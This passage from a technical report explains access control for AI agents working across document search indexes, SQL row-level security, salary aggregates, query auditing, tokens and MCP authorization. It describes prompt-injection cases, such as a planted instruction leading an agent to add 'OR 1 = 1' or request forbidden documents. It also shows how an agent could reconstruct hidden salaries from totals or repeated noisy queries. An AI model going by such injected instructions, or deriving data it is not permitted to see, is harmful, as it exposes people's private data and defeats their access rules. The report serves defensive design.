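At 50,000 chunks, the search returned one in 500 of the results it should have. For the example employee with 1% access, expected recall at the same size is about 0.05, because the search returns an average of 0.25 of a result out of the best five. The two figures are not directly comparable because Arceo and Narsing do not report what share of the index their test user could read. Their recall equals 100 divided by the number of chunks at every size, as it would if the number of documents belonging to the user stayed constant while other tenants added more.

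This failure is easy to overlook because the search returns no error and the filter takes only about two milliseconds longer at 50,000 chunks than at 100. An agent that receives an empty list may tell the analyst that no logistics budget exists, or use its remaining steps to reword a query that was fine.

Pre-filtering avoids the problem by keeping forbidden chunks from competing for places in the results. It can also improve the results. In the test with nearly indistinguishable tenants, it raised the share of relevant results in the top five from 20% to 43%. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that can apply the filter during the search, such as Qdrant, Milvus or the pgvector extension for PostgreSQL. OGX filters the results again after the search in case of a database error.

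Arceo and Narsing think post-filtering reduces recall but not security. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls it insufficient alone, because the database has already released the forbidden chunk and only one filter keeps it from reaching the model. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated realistic bugs in filters that an application applies after retrieval. Two of 1,000 queries leaked, compared with none when PostgreSQL did the filtering. The rate depends on which bugs the simulation included, so the direction of the difference is more informative than its size.

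Post-filtering can also leak information without returning a forbidden chunk. Espiritu and Cash (2026) show in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* that when the system searches everything before filtering, a user can reconstruct hidden records or text from indirect signals such as response times and relevance scores. OGX explicitly excludes such attacks from its guarantee.

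Preventing all unauthorized retrieval is also a narrow measure of protection. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for document search, groups 26 results on blocking access. Nearly all are improvements, but the survey points out that they do not measure what happens after an authorized user receives the text.

### Why narrow filters strain the index

Searching only permitted chunks is difficult because the index's structure depends on all the chunks. Comparing a query with every vector is practical for 50,000 chunks but slow for many millions. Large systems therefore use approximate indexes, which find most of the nearest vectors without checking every vector. A popular design, HNSW, links each vector to a few of its neighbors. The search starts at one vector and follows links to vectors closer to the query.

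If each vector has 16 links and the user may read 1% of the chunks, a vector links to only 0.16 permitted chunks on average. If the search follows only links to permitted chunks, it soon reaches a dead end and misses permitted chunks elsewhere. If it also passes through forbidden chunks, it can reach the rest but spends nearly all its time on vectors it will discard.

Adding links helps only up to a point. *Curator* (Jin, Maggs and colleagues, 2026) explains that if each vector needs $m$ permitted neighbors and the filter admits a share $s$ of the index, each vector needs about $m/s$ links. With $m = 16$ and $s = 0.01$, that is 1,600 links per vector, which uses a lot of memory and makes the index slow to build.

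Searching more deeply is expensive too. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, define an inflation factor for an index $I$ and a role $r$:

$$\lambda = \left\lceil \frac{|I|}{|I \cap A_r|} \right\rceil,$$

where $A_r$ is the set of chunks the role may read. To maintain recall, the search has to keep about $\lambda$ times as many candidates. For the employee who may read 500 of 50,000 chunks, $\lambda = 100$. A search that would normally keep 50 candidates to find the best five now has to keep 5,000. It would be quicker to ignore the links and compare the query with each of her 500 readable chunks.

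*FAVOR* (2026) scans only the permitted vectors when they make up less than 1% of the index, and searches the graph otherwise. But scan time depends on the number of permitted vectors, not their share of the index, so in an index of 50 million, a scan could still cover nearly half a million vectors.

Jin and colleagues propose a second index, Curator, for such cases. It groups similar vectors into a tree of clusters and records which branches contain vectors matching each label. Where matches are rare, it uses larger clusters so the search does not have to open many nearly empty ones. With Curator added to existing graph indexes, searches with narrow filters were up to 20 times faster than a direct scan. Building the indexes took 5.5% longer and required 4.3% more memory.

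Tests of existing systems disagree about how the strain shows up:

- In *RACORN* (2026), ordinary HNSW kept its recall under narrow filters, but its response time grew in proportion to $1/s$. ACORN-1 and NaviX, two methods designed for filtered search, lost recall.
- *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) found that narrow filters lowered recall under both pre-filtering and post-filtering. Milvus, which combines several search methods, was an exception.
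- *Attribute Filtering in Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) reports that when only 0.1% of items matched, HNSW in the search library Faiss failed completely, while Milvus still gave reliable answers because it divides the data into partitions.

One likely reason for the disagreement is that the systems differ in how long they keep searching after most candidates have failed the filter. These results qualify Arceo and Narsing's claim that filtering during the search removes the recall problem entirely. Such filtering stops forbidden chunks from crowding out permitted ones, but the index may still miss permitted chunks. A company should therefore measure recall separately for the employees with the least access, since an average over all employees can hide their empty results.

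### One shared index or several

Another way to avoid searching forbidden chunks is to build a separate index for each role. Each search is then fast and needs no filter, but the system must store each chunk once for every role that may read it.

Suppose finance alone may read 6,000 chunks, human resources (HR) alone may read 1,000, and both may read another 3,000.

| Layout | Chunks stored | What a search by HR covers |
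|---|---|---|
| One shared index | 10,000 | 10,000 chunks, 6,000 of them forbidden |
| One index per role | 13,000 | One index of 4,000 permitted chunks |
| One index per set of readers | 10,000 | Two indexes, of 1,000 and 3,000 permitted chunks |

Building one index for each distinct set of readers stores each chunk only once and keeps users from searching chunks they may not read. But dozens of roles can produce hundreds of such sets, many of them tiny, and each search would have to cover many indexes. Building one index per role instead duplicates every chunk that several roles may read. In Han and colleagues' three datasets, which had 64 to 87 roles each, this took 5.3 to 15.1 times the storage of a shared index.

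*HONEYBEE* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a layout between these extremes. Companies usually have far fewer roles than employees, and roles change less often than the people who hold them, so HoneyBee organizes its indexes around roles. It starts with one shared index and repeatedly splits off groups of roles until it reaches a memory limit, choosing the splits expected to increase speed the most for the extra memory. Some indexes still contain chunks that a given user may not read, so the system filters the results before returning them.

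In Zhong and colleagues' tests, HoneyBee answered queries up to 13.5 times faster than a shared index filtered by PostgreSQL, but used 1.24 times the memory. HoneyBee was about as fast as a separate index for each role and required 90.4% less additional memory. Dividing the data further, into separate indexes for each user or combination of roles, increased memory more than 50-fold but less than doubled the speed.

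HoneyBee keeps all of a role's chunks in one index, while VEDA, the design by Han and colleagues, can spread them across several. VEDA starts with one block for each set of readers, then improves the layout by copying and merging blocks. Copying a block into another index uses more storage but can reduce the number of indexes a role has to search. Merging two blocks uses no extra storage but may mix in chunks that some roles cannot read. VEDA chooses the operations that save the most search time within a storage budget. It scans blocks of up to about 3,000 vectors directly instead of indexing them.

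VEDA first searches the blocks and indexes that contain only permitted chunks, which gives it a provisional list of the best results. It then briefly searches each mixed index and continues only if that index could still contain a better result.

Han and colleagues report that VEDA was 8.7 to 42.6 times faster than HoneyBee across three datasets and several storage budgets. A variant, EffVEDA, was 8.5 to 32.6 times faster than HoneyBee and took two to four seconds to divide a million vectors, compared with one to 22 minutes for VEDA. These comparisons come from VEDA's developers and use generated access rules. The speedups cannot be multiplied by HoneyBee's own, because the two teams used different data and baselines.

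Han and colleagues also note that a shared index with a filter is more efficient when a user may read most of the data. Partitioning is therefore most useful for employees with narrow access. It suits stable roles better than rules like the analyst's, which depend on her assigned departments. The company could treat "logistics reader" and "marketing reader" as roles, but it could not build an index in advance for every condition a policy might include.

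Besides improving speed, separating data limits the harm from programming mistakes. If a programmer forgets the filter on a shared index, every document in it is exposed. If the board's papers are in their own index and the analyst's agent has no credential for it, the same mistake cannot expose them. Their contents also cannot affect how long her searches take or how the results are ranked. The design in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* keeps most documents in a shared index, with filters before and after the search, and puts the restricted class in a separate index. Separating everything would duplicate many documents and make it harder to combine results from different indexes.

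### When the index's permissions are out of date

Each of these filters relies on a copy of the permission data stored in the index. The original is in the document system, where a manager can change who may read a folder at any time. If the manager removes the analyst from a folder at 9 a.m. and the index updates at 2 a.m. the next day, her agent can find the folder's contents for another 17 hours. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered permission checks applies to the whole index.

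How soon a revoked right stops working depends on where the system stores the information it checks. If it looks up the analyst's departments at every search, removing logistics from her departments takes effect immediately. If a document's label is stored in the index and someone changes it from "internal" to "board", the filter will use the old label until the index updates. Storing a list of individual readers with every chunk is the worst arrangement, because a single change in a team's membership requires updating every chunk the team may read. Storing the team's name instead, and looking up the analyst's teams when she searches, avoids most of that work.

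When separate databases store a document's metadata and its vector, an update can reach one before the other. *Beyond Similarity Search* measured an average delay of 3.54 milliseconds between the metadata change and the matching vector change. A single database can make both changes at once, but the delay is negligible compared with the hours a company may wait for its next scheduled update.

Updates can also go wrong if old permissions combine with new content. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, call this the "new enemy" problem and describe two ways it can happen in Google's authorization system:

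- Alice removes Bob from a folder, then asks Charlie to move new documents into it. The documents inherit the folder's permissions. If the system processes these changes in the wrong order, Bob can see the new documents.
- Alice removes Bob from a document, then asks Charlie to add something to it. If the system checks Bob's access against an old copy of the permissions, he can read the addition.

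Bob was entitled to read what was there before Alice removed him, so he may already know it. But Alice waited to add the new material until she thought he was gone.

Zanzibar prevents this with timestamps. When someone saves a new version of a document, the application asks Zanzibar for a token that encodes the current time, and stores the token with that version. Whenever a user later tries to open the document, the application sends the token with its request. Zanzibar then has to check permissions as they stood at that time or later. If Alice removed Bob at time $T_r$ and Charlie's addition has timestamp $T_c$, then

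$$T_r < T_c \leq T_{\text{check}},$$

so the check takes Bob's removal into account. Zanzibar does not have to consult the very latest permissions each time, which would require slow communication between distant data centers. As a result, Bob may keep access to the old version for a short while. If even that is unacceptable, an application can require a check that reflects a particular revocation.

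A document index has no such protection unless its builders add it. Zanzibar offers a feed of permission changes that an index can follow, which shortens the delay before a change reaches the index but does not eliminate it. For an index of many code repositories, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends building each new version privately and publishing it all at once, so that no search combines old and new records. It also recommends checking the caller's identity at retrieval and regularly comparing the index with its sources. Even in a complete version, permissions become outdated as soon as someone changes the originals.

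The more dependable remedy is to recheck each result at the source. The index uses its stored permissions to find candidates. Before any of them enter the agent's context, the system asks the document store or authorization service whether the user may still read them. If $A_u^{\text{old}}$ is the set of chunks that the index treats as readable and $A_u^{\text{now}}$ the set that is readable now, the agent receives

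$$\text{top}_k(q, A_u^{\text{old}}) \cap A_u^{\text{now}}.$$

Everything in this set is in $A_u^{\text{now}}$, so the agent receives no document that the user has lost the right to read, however old the index is. Newly granted access may take longer to have an effect. If a manager shared a folder with the analyst this morning, the search will not return its documents until the next index update, and the recheck cannot add documents that the search did not find.

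Rechecking works best together with pre-filtering. If the index ignored permissions, the employee who can read 1% of the documents would need about 500 checks to get five results. With a filter that is only slightly out of date, five or ten checks will usually be enough. Pang and colleagues report that a search at Google often requires tens to hundreds of checks. Even at busy times, half of Zanzibar's routine checks finished within about 3 milliseconds and 99% within about 20. A system can run several checks in parallel, so the delay is small compared with the seconds a model takes to respond. The delay would be more noticeable at a company whose document system answers checks more slowly.

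The text in the index is a copy as well. Suppose a finance manager deletes individual salaries from a budget memo. The analyst still has permission to read the memo, so a recheck allows it, but the indexed chunk contains the salaries until the next update. To avoid this, the system can use the index only to locate the memo and then fetch the current text from the document store. If it serves text from the index, it should first confirm that the chunk comes from the current version.

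## How are rows and columns protected when an agent queries a database?

A database can check the analyst's permissions against the original data each time her agent sends a query, which avoids the outdated copies that weaken a search index. But when the agent requests an average or a total, the answer depends on rows that don't appear in it. Leaving out rows the analyst isn't allowed to see can make the answer wrong, and including them can reveal what they contain.

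A salary table with four rows is enough to show both problems. The analyst may read the rows for marketing and logistics.

| Employee | Department | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing assistant | marketing | 50,000 |
| Logistics planner | logistics | 70,000 |
| Engineer | engineering | 110,000 |
| Director | management | 170,000 |

### Four ways to restrict a table

SQL databases commonly offer four controls:

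- A column grant lets an account read some columns of a table and not others. It treats all rows alike, so it can't separate logistics salaries from engineering salaries.
- A view is a stored query that users can search as if it were a table. An administrator can define one that contains only marketing and logistics, then give the analyst access to the view and not to the table. Her agent has to know that it should query the view.
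- Row-level security attaches a condition to the table itself. The agent writes an ordinary query, and the database adds the condition for the current user.
- Masking returns the row but replaces a protected value with a blank or a placeholder.

Column permissions must apply to the columns used in a query's conditions as well as those in its output. A search for the names of employees who earn more than 150,000 displays no salaries, but it reveals who earns more than that amount.

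In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, an administrator could write the analyst's rule like this:

```sql
ALTER TABLE salaries ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY assigned_departments ON salaries
FOR SELECT
USING (department IN
  (SELECT department FROM assignments
   WHERE analyst = current_user));
```

Suppose the agent looks for salaries above 60,000:

```sql
SELECT employee, salary FROM salaries
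WHERE salary > 60000;
```

The database runs the equivalent of this query instead:

```sql
SELECT employee, salary FROM salaries
WHERE (salary > 60000)
  AND department IN ('marketing', 'logistics');
```

The first version would return the planner, the engineer and the director, while the second returns only the planner. A model that follows a planted instruction might add `OR 1 = 1`, which is always true, to get every row. The parentheses make the database's own condition apply to everything in the model's condition, so the addition can't return rows from other departments.

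If row-level security is switched on but no policy exists, PostgreSQL returns no rows, so it denies access by default, as Cedar does. But PostgreSQL normally exempts the table's owner from these restrictions and always exempts superusers, so an agent that connects through either kind of account can read every salary. Views also run with their owner's permissions by default, so a reporting view that the table's owner built years ago may expose rows that row-level security now hides.

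### Where the added condition comes from

Stonebraker and Wong (1974), in *Access Control in a Relational Data Base Management System by Query Modification*, described how INGRES, an early database system at Berkeley, could restrict access by adding conditions to a user's query. In their example, an employee called Smith may see only information about himself. When he asks for Jones's salary, the system adds the condition that the employee's name is Smith. No row meets both conditions, so Smith gets an empty result.

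INGRES stores a set of permissions for each user. Each permission lists some columns and a condition on the rows. In the simplest case, a query with condition $Q$ goes through three steps:

1. The system collects every column that the query uses, whether in its output or in its conditions.
2. It selects the permissions that cover all those columns. Call their conditions $P_1, \dots, P_k$.
3. It replaces $Q$ with $Q \wedge (P_1 \vee \dots \vee P_k)$.

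Once the system has added the access conditions to a query, the database can run it without further checks. Stonebraker and Wong expected the overhead to be negligible in most cases, and an added condition can even speed up a query by letting the database use an index.

Their method sometimes returns less than the user's permissions allow. In one example, Jones may see the names, managers and salaries of employees who earn more than their managers. He asks for those employees, but his query uses the employee table twice, once for the employees and once for their managers, and the system restricts both uses. He gets only the employees whose managers also earn more than their own managers. A simpler request for names and salaries would have returned the full list, but an agent would have no reason to try it, because the shorter list looks complete.

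Commercial database vendors adopted the idea. Oracle describes its Virtual Private Database feature as adding a dynamic `WHERE` clause to a user's SQL statement. Oracle's newer Deep Data Security feature also controls access to individual cells, so a manager could see an employee's phone number but not the employee's salary. Sacheth (2026), in *Oracle Deep Data Security Guide*, argues that rules in application code are no longer sufficient, because AI-generated applications can omit them and agents with direct SQL access can bypass them.

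The added condition has to refer to the analyst as well as the agent's own account. In Oracle's Deep Data Security, the application passes on the human user's identity, for example in a signed token.

### A correct query with a wrong answer

Suppose the analyst asks how the logistics planner's pay compares with the company average. The four salaries add up to 400,000, so the average is 100,000. The agent writes a correct query:

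```sql
SELECT AVG(salary) FROM salaries;
```

The database adds the row condition, averages 50,000 and 70,000, and returns 60,000 without marking the figure as partial. The agent may then report that the planner earns 10,000 more than the company average, when the planner earns 30,000 less.

Stonebraker and Wong also noticed this problem. If an employee who may see salaries only in the toy department asks for the company average, they get the toy department's average instead. In the paper's sample data, the employee would get 12,500 rather than 18,500.

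Silent filtering does less harm to simple lists than to other results. A filtered list of salaries is incomplete, but every salary on it is correct. Counts, averages, maximums and claims that something is absent can be false. Suppose an agent can read a staff directory of four employees and wants to find everyone who does not earn more than 100,000. It starts with the directory and removes anyone with a higher salary in the salary table. The filter has hidden all such salaries, so the agent removes nobody and the result wrongly includes the director.

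*On the Correctness Criteria of Fine-Grained Access Control in Relational Databases* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2007) proposes a formal definition of a correct answer under such rules. Its requirements include security, meaning that the answer discloses no forbidden information, and soundness, meaning that it contains nothing the unrestricted query would not have returned. The list with the director on it is unsound because the unrestricted query would have left the director out.

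Masking can produce a different wrong average. If the database returns all four rows but blanks out the two forbidden salaries, SQL's averaging function skips the blanks and again gives 60,000. An agent that instead divides the sum of the two visible salaries by all four rows gets 30,000.

According to Oracle's *Use Access Check Functions*, Deep Data Security returns NULL, the database's marker for a missing value, in place of a value it withholds, so the result looks the same as if nobody had entered a value. Oracle provides a function that distinguishes the two cases. In its example, a manager lists his team's social security numbers, and the query shows a placeholder wherever he lacks permission. An agent could use the same function to count the withheld salaries before it reports an average salary. The function can't detect rows that the database leaves out entirely, because there is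 no cell to test.

### Filtering or refusing

In *Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control* (2004), Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues called silent filtering the "Truman model", after the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero mistakes a staged town for the real world. They proposed a "non-Truman" model, in which the database either runs a query unchanged or rejects it and tells the user.

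To choose, the database tests whether the user could have worked out the answer from permitted data. Administrators define authorization views, which describe what each user may see. Let $D$ be the contents of the database and $V(D)$ what the user's views show. A query $Q$ is unconditionally valid if there is a query $Q'$ on the views such that

$$Q(D) = Q'(V(D)) \quad \text{for every possible } D.$$

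The average salary in logistics passes this test because the analyst's view contains every row needed to calculate it. The company average fails because a change in the director's salary would change the average but not the analyst's view, so no query on the view could always give the right answer.

Some queries are valid only for certain data. *Access Control by Query Modification* (Byun, 2004) describes a rule that lets users see average grades for courses with more than ten students. A query for the average grade in course 101 is then valid only if more than ten students enrolled. In such cases, the equation above has to hold only for databases that look the same to the user as the real one. The decision to allow a query therefore depends on what the user can already see, and a refusal reveals nothing more.

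The test is difficult to carry out because no program can determine for every pair of SQL queries whether they always give the same result. A practical checker therefore relies on a limited set of inference rules, and it will refuse some valid queries because it can't prove they are valid.

Current products respond differently to a forbidden query. Fei and Yang contrast MySQL, which returns an error when a user lacks permission, with Snowflake, whose dynamic masking can suppress results silently. An error may stop the agent's task, but it also prompts the agent to request the average for marketing and logistics and label it correctly.

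Refusals can reveal that hidden data exists. Suppose the agent searches for salaries in a department called "merger office". If the database refuses only when hidden rows match and otherwise returns an empty list, a refusal confirms that the office exists. To prevent this, the database could refuse all searches outside the analyst's departments, whether or not the department exists. Silent filtering also avoids the problem, because it returns an empty list either way.

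A company could keep the filter and have the agent's database tool add a notice to every result from the salary table, such as "covers marketing and logistics only". Because the notice is always there, it doesn't reveal whether a particular query matched hidden rows. The model no longer has to infer that a filter exists, but it still has to pass the notice on to the analyst.

### Working out a hidden salary from totals

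The company could also let the analyst see totals for all staff while withholding individual rows. She would then get the correct average. But suppose her agent requests two totals:

| Query | Answer |
|---|---|
| Total salary of all four employees | 400,000 |
| Total salary of everyone except the director | 230,000 |

The difference is the director's salary, 170,000. Requiring each total to cover at least three people would not help, because both of these do.

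Stonebraker and Wong considered four rules for calculations of this kind:

1. Allow all of them.
2. Allow those that cover enough rows.
3. Allow those that cover the whole table.
4. Apply the user's row condition inside the calculation.

They rejected the first rule because a user could request the average salary of everyone called Smith. They rejected the second because a user can combine several large groups. Suppose $n$ employees have names from Evans onward in the alphabet, with average salary $a$, and the employees after Evans have average salary $b$. Then Evans earns

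$$na - (n-1)b.$$

In their sample data, the salaries of the four employees from Evans onward average 19,750 and those of the three after Evans average about 21,667, so Evans earns 14,000.

INGRES let administrators choose between the third and fourth rules. The fourth gives the misleading averages described above. The third gives the true company average, but it can give different answers to logically identical queries. If the user adds a condition that every row meets, such as a name later in the alphabet than "AAAAA", the system no longer treats the calculation as covering the whole table, so it applies the access policy's row condition.

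The third rule also works less well when the table changes. If the company total rises from 400,000 to 490,000 when one new colleague joins, the analyst can tell that the newcomer earns 90,000. Outside knowledge can also weaken the rule. The analyst can subtract the two salaries she may see from the company total and learn that the engineer and the director together earn 280,000. If the engineer tells her what he earns, she can work out the director's salary.

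### Checking each query against earlier ones

Row rules can't prevent this kind of inference because they are applied to each query separately. Query auditing compares a new query with the ones the database has already answered. An offline auditor examines past queries and answers to find out whether they revealed something forbidden. An online auditor decides whether to answer the next query, so it enforces policy at retrieval rather than afterward.

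For totals, the basic check is a matter of linear algebra. Write each query as a list of ones and zeros that shows which employees it includes. The total for all four employees is $(1,1,1,1)$, and the total without the director is $(1,1,1,0)$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$(1,1,1,1) - (1,1,1,0) = (0,0,0,1),$$

which represents the director alone. An auditor can refuse any new total that would make it possible to isolate one person by adding, subtracting or scaling the answered queries. This check uses only the queries, not the salaries.

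With other calculations, the decision to answer or refuse may depend on the hidden data, and refusals then reveal information about it. Suppose a company has three engineers who each earn 110,000. A user requests their total salary and gets 330,000, then requests the highest salary. An auditor that checks the data will refuse, because a maximum of 110,000 would show that all three earn that amount. If the maximum had been any higher, the auditor would have answered, since the user could not have told which engineer earned it. A user who knows how the auditor works can therefore infer from the refusal that each engineer earns 110,000.

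Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim addressed this problem in 2005 with simulatable auditing. The auditor must decide whether to answer a new query using only that query and past queries and answers. An outsider with the same information could simulate the decision, so it can't reveal anything new, according to lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin.

In the example, a simulatable auditor considers every set of three salaries that adds up to 330,000. For one of those sets, the maximum would reveal everyone's salary, so the auditor refuses to give the maximum whatever the true salaries are. The refusal therefore reveals nothing about the salaries, but the auditor also refuses when the engineers earn 100,000, 110,000 and 120,000, even though the maximum would not have revealed anyone's salary.

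Kenthapadi and his colleagues also considered partial disclosure. Learning that the director earns between 169,000 and 171,000 is nearly as revealing as learning the exact figure. They proposed a stricter standard, under which answers must not greatly change the probability that a salary lies in any such narrow range. They also showed how to audit totals under this standard.

*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* presents a method that calculates what each refusal to answer a query reveals and takes that into account when judging later queries. This requires solving a series of optimization problems. Online auditing generally takes a lot of computation, as *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* points out, because the auditor has to compare each query with the answers it has already given.

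### What changes when an agent can send thousands of queries

An agent can plan the queries and do the arithmetic needed to work out individual salaries from totals faster than a person can. For a company with 500 employees, 500 suitably chosen totals are enough to calculate every salary exactly. At 20 queries a minute, an agent could collect them in 25 minutes.

The agent may also reveal a salary without anyone intending it. To explain a rise in costs, it might compare totals with and without certain groups, and two of those groups may differ by one person. With both totals in its context, the model can subtract one from the other to get that person's salary.

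Such attacks can work without exact totals. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* describes reconstruction attacks, which use aggregate statistics to estimate a sensitive feature of everyone in a dataset. Adding a random error to each answer gives limited protection if the agent can repeat its query. If the error has a standard deviation of 10,000, the average of $k$ answers has a standard deviation of $10{,}000/\sqrt{k}$, so 10,000 repetitions reduce it to 100. The database could give the same answer each time a query is repeated, but the agent can get around this by adding a condition that changes the query's wording but not its meaning, like the one about "AAAAA".

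Differential privacy is a more rigorous way to add noise. It limits how much any one person's data can affect the probability of each possible set of answers, and the limit covers all the answers together. The noise therefore has to grow with the number of queries. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees who earn 100,000 on average and at most 200,000. For $k$ total-salary queries under an overall privacy limit $\varepsilon$, where a smaller value means stronger protection, a standard method adds noise with an average size of

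$$\frac{200{,}000 \times k}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, a single query has an average error of 200,000, or 0.02% of the company's total. With 1,000 queries, each has an average error of 200 million, or 20%. More careful accounting reduces the noise, but a limit that works well for a few published statistics may still leave an agent that queries freely with inaccurate answers.

Auditing has a similar problem. Once the database has given the total for all staff, it has to refuse the total without the director, and vice versa. An agent's exploratory queries can therefore block a query it needs for its report. The auditor also has to keep each user's history across sessions and helper agents, or the agent could request one total today and the other tomorrow. Two users can still get around this by sharing their answers.

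A simpler option is to offer only salary totals for groups that don't overlap, such as departments with at least five people. The agent can't combine those totals to work out one employee's salary, however many times it requests them, as long as the groups stay the same and the users don't already know any of the salaries. The company could publish the totals once a year so that they don't change whenever someone joins or leaves.

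### Designs for a database agent

The main designs give the agent different amounts of freedom.

| Design | What it prevents | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only account | Changes to the data | Little for reporting work |
| Fixed queries with values to fill in | Queries that nobody approved | No answers to unforeseen questions |
| Free SQL under row rules | Direct reads of forbidden rows | Misleading totals, or refusals |
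| Free SQL with results hidden from the model | Planted text in the data influencing the model | No follow-up on what the results show |

A read-only account is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't stop the agent from reading every salary. It works best combined with one of the other designs.

With fixed queries, a developer writes the SQL in advance and leaves placeholders for values:

```sql
SELECT month, SUM(overtime) FROM payroll
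WHERE department = :department
GROUP BY month;
```

The model chooses this query and supplies "logistics" for the placeholder. If it supplies `logistics' OR 1 = 1`, the database looks for a department with that exact name and finds none. But the placeholder does not stop the model from supplying "engineering", so the tool or a row rule still has to check the department against the analyst's permissions.

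*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes such templates in its action-selector pattern. The model chooses from approved actions and never receives their results, so text in the database can't influence it. If the analyst's agent receives the results to write its report, it loses that protection but still can't run a query outside the approved list. The greater drawback is that templates are inflexible. A developer who wrote one for monthly overtime may not have written one for overtime by warehouse.

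When the model can write any SQL query, the analyst can ask about anything in the tables she may read, and the row rules apply to whatever the model writes. Security then depends less on the model's own compliance with access rules, but its mistakes can still make answers wrong. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) reports that the best published test result on the original BIRD questions, which have no access rules, is 81.67%, so nearly one query in five was wrong even with full access to the data. If an average is unexpectedly low, the analyst may not be able to tell whether the query was faulty or a row was hidden.

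Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also discuss an agent that writes SQL and then uses Python to analyze the results. In their safer design, the model writes both programs in advance and never reads the rows. This keeps an instruction planted in an employee's record from reaching the model, but it also means the agent can't judge whether the data answers the question. With this design, the analyst's agent would chart logistics salaries without noticing the jump that led it to search the mailbox.

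They recommend running the Python code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the connections the code needs. This limits damage to other systems, but the code can still disclose database contents in its charts. Asking the user to approve every query would be impractical, because the number of requests grows with each question and each round of the agent's work.

A company can combine these designs. The analyst's agent could use free SQL under row rules for marketing and logistics, and a fixed query for the company average. The fixed query must read rows that the analyst may not see, which Oracle supports by letting trusted application code temporarily raise a user's privileges for a specific operation. That code could calculate the average of all four salaries and return 100,000 without returning the individual salaries. It should not let the agent choose which employees to include,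 because the agent could work out the director's salary by comparing this average with one that excludes the director.

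## Why is one policy hard to enforce across many tools and databases?

The analyst has one set of permissions, but each store her agent reads from checks them differently. The document index checks by label, the salary table by row, and the mailbox by folder. Even if each check is well built, enforcement can fail where the systems connect, most easily when a tool reads data under its own account instead of the analyst's.

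### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Programs misused their authority long before agents existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write there. Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. A user who knew the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

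Checking file names would not have solved this, because some users had good reasons to write to that directory and the billing file was not the only sensitive one in it. According to Hardy, the underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own license, and no way to specify which one it was using when it opened a file. Tymshare added a command for choosing between them, but some programs needed authority from more than two sources.

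An agent's document tool can fail in the same way if its own account can open every document. If the model passes the tool a board paper's identifier, perhaps because of a planted instruction, the document store checks the tool's account and returns the paper.

Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its use. The user hands the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler writes to whatever that capability refers to. A user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no capability for it, so they can't get the compiler to write there just by giving the file's name. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems are fundamentally different from access lists.

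Agents often use references that look like capabilities but offer less protection. A tool may return a handle, such as a shopping cart ID, which the model supplies in later calls. In Hardy's design the capability itself grants access, but a handle is ordinary text that someone could guess or copy from the context. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore forbids tools from accepting a handle as proof of identity and recommends tying each handle to the user it was created for.

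### Carrying the analyst's identity to the data

Most company systems use access lists, so the usual remedy is to send the user's identity along with each request. OAuth does this with tokens, which are digital passes that a service can verify. Silverlock describes an OAuth standard called token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another that is valid for a particular service and a narrower set of operations. In simplified form, the salary tool might receive this:

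```json
{
  "sub": "analyst",
  "aud": "salary-database",
  "scope": "salaries.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "salary-tool",
    "act": { "sub": "cost-report-agent" }
  }
}
```

The token identifies the analyst as the person the request is for (`sub`) and the salary database as the only service that should accept the token (`aud`). The `act` entries record the chain of software acting for her, starting with the most recent. The database can then apply the analyst's row rule, and the log can show both who asked and which tool made the request.

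The alternatives lose part of this information:

| What the tool presents to the database | Whom the database can identify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's own account | The tool | Every user gets the tool's access |
| The analyst's original token, passed along | The analyst | One stolen token may work at several services |
| An exchanged token | The analyst and the tool | The database's login system has to support the exchange |

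A thief could still use an exchanged token until it expires. A further standard ties the token to a secret key, so the token is useless without the key. But Silverlock points out that the proof that the sender holds the key covers only the address and type of a request, not its contents. Someone could still change "logistics" to "engineering" inside the request, so the software that checks the request has to send exactly the version it approved.

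### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for such connections. In MCP's terms, the agent's software is the client, and a program that offers tools is a server. The current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), date from July 2026 and build on OAuth:

- Authorization is optional. Servers that support it and communicate over the web should follow the specification. Tools that run on the user's own machine and exchange text directly with the client should instead take their credentials from the machine's settings.
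- A client must state which server it wants a token for, and a server must reject any token issued for a different one.
- If a token lacks a permission, the server should tell the client which permissions the operation needs, so that the client can request them.

A companion page, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), prohibits a server that fetches data from another service from passing along the client's token. The server needs a separate token from the other service's login system. The security guidance gives several reasons for the ban, including that the other service's logs may show the wrong source for a request.

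The specification does not define how a server should get a separate token that still identifies the analyst. The developer peteski22 (2025) argued that this gap in the June 2025 version kept even official implementations from following the recommended practice. According to *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), the July revision made six refinements, such as checking which login system sent a response, but added no fundamentally new authorization concepts. A developer can therefore comply with the specification and still give the salary tool its own broad database account, which recreates the problem Hardy described.

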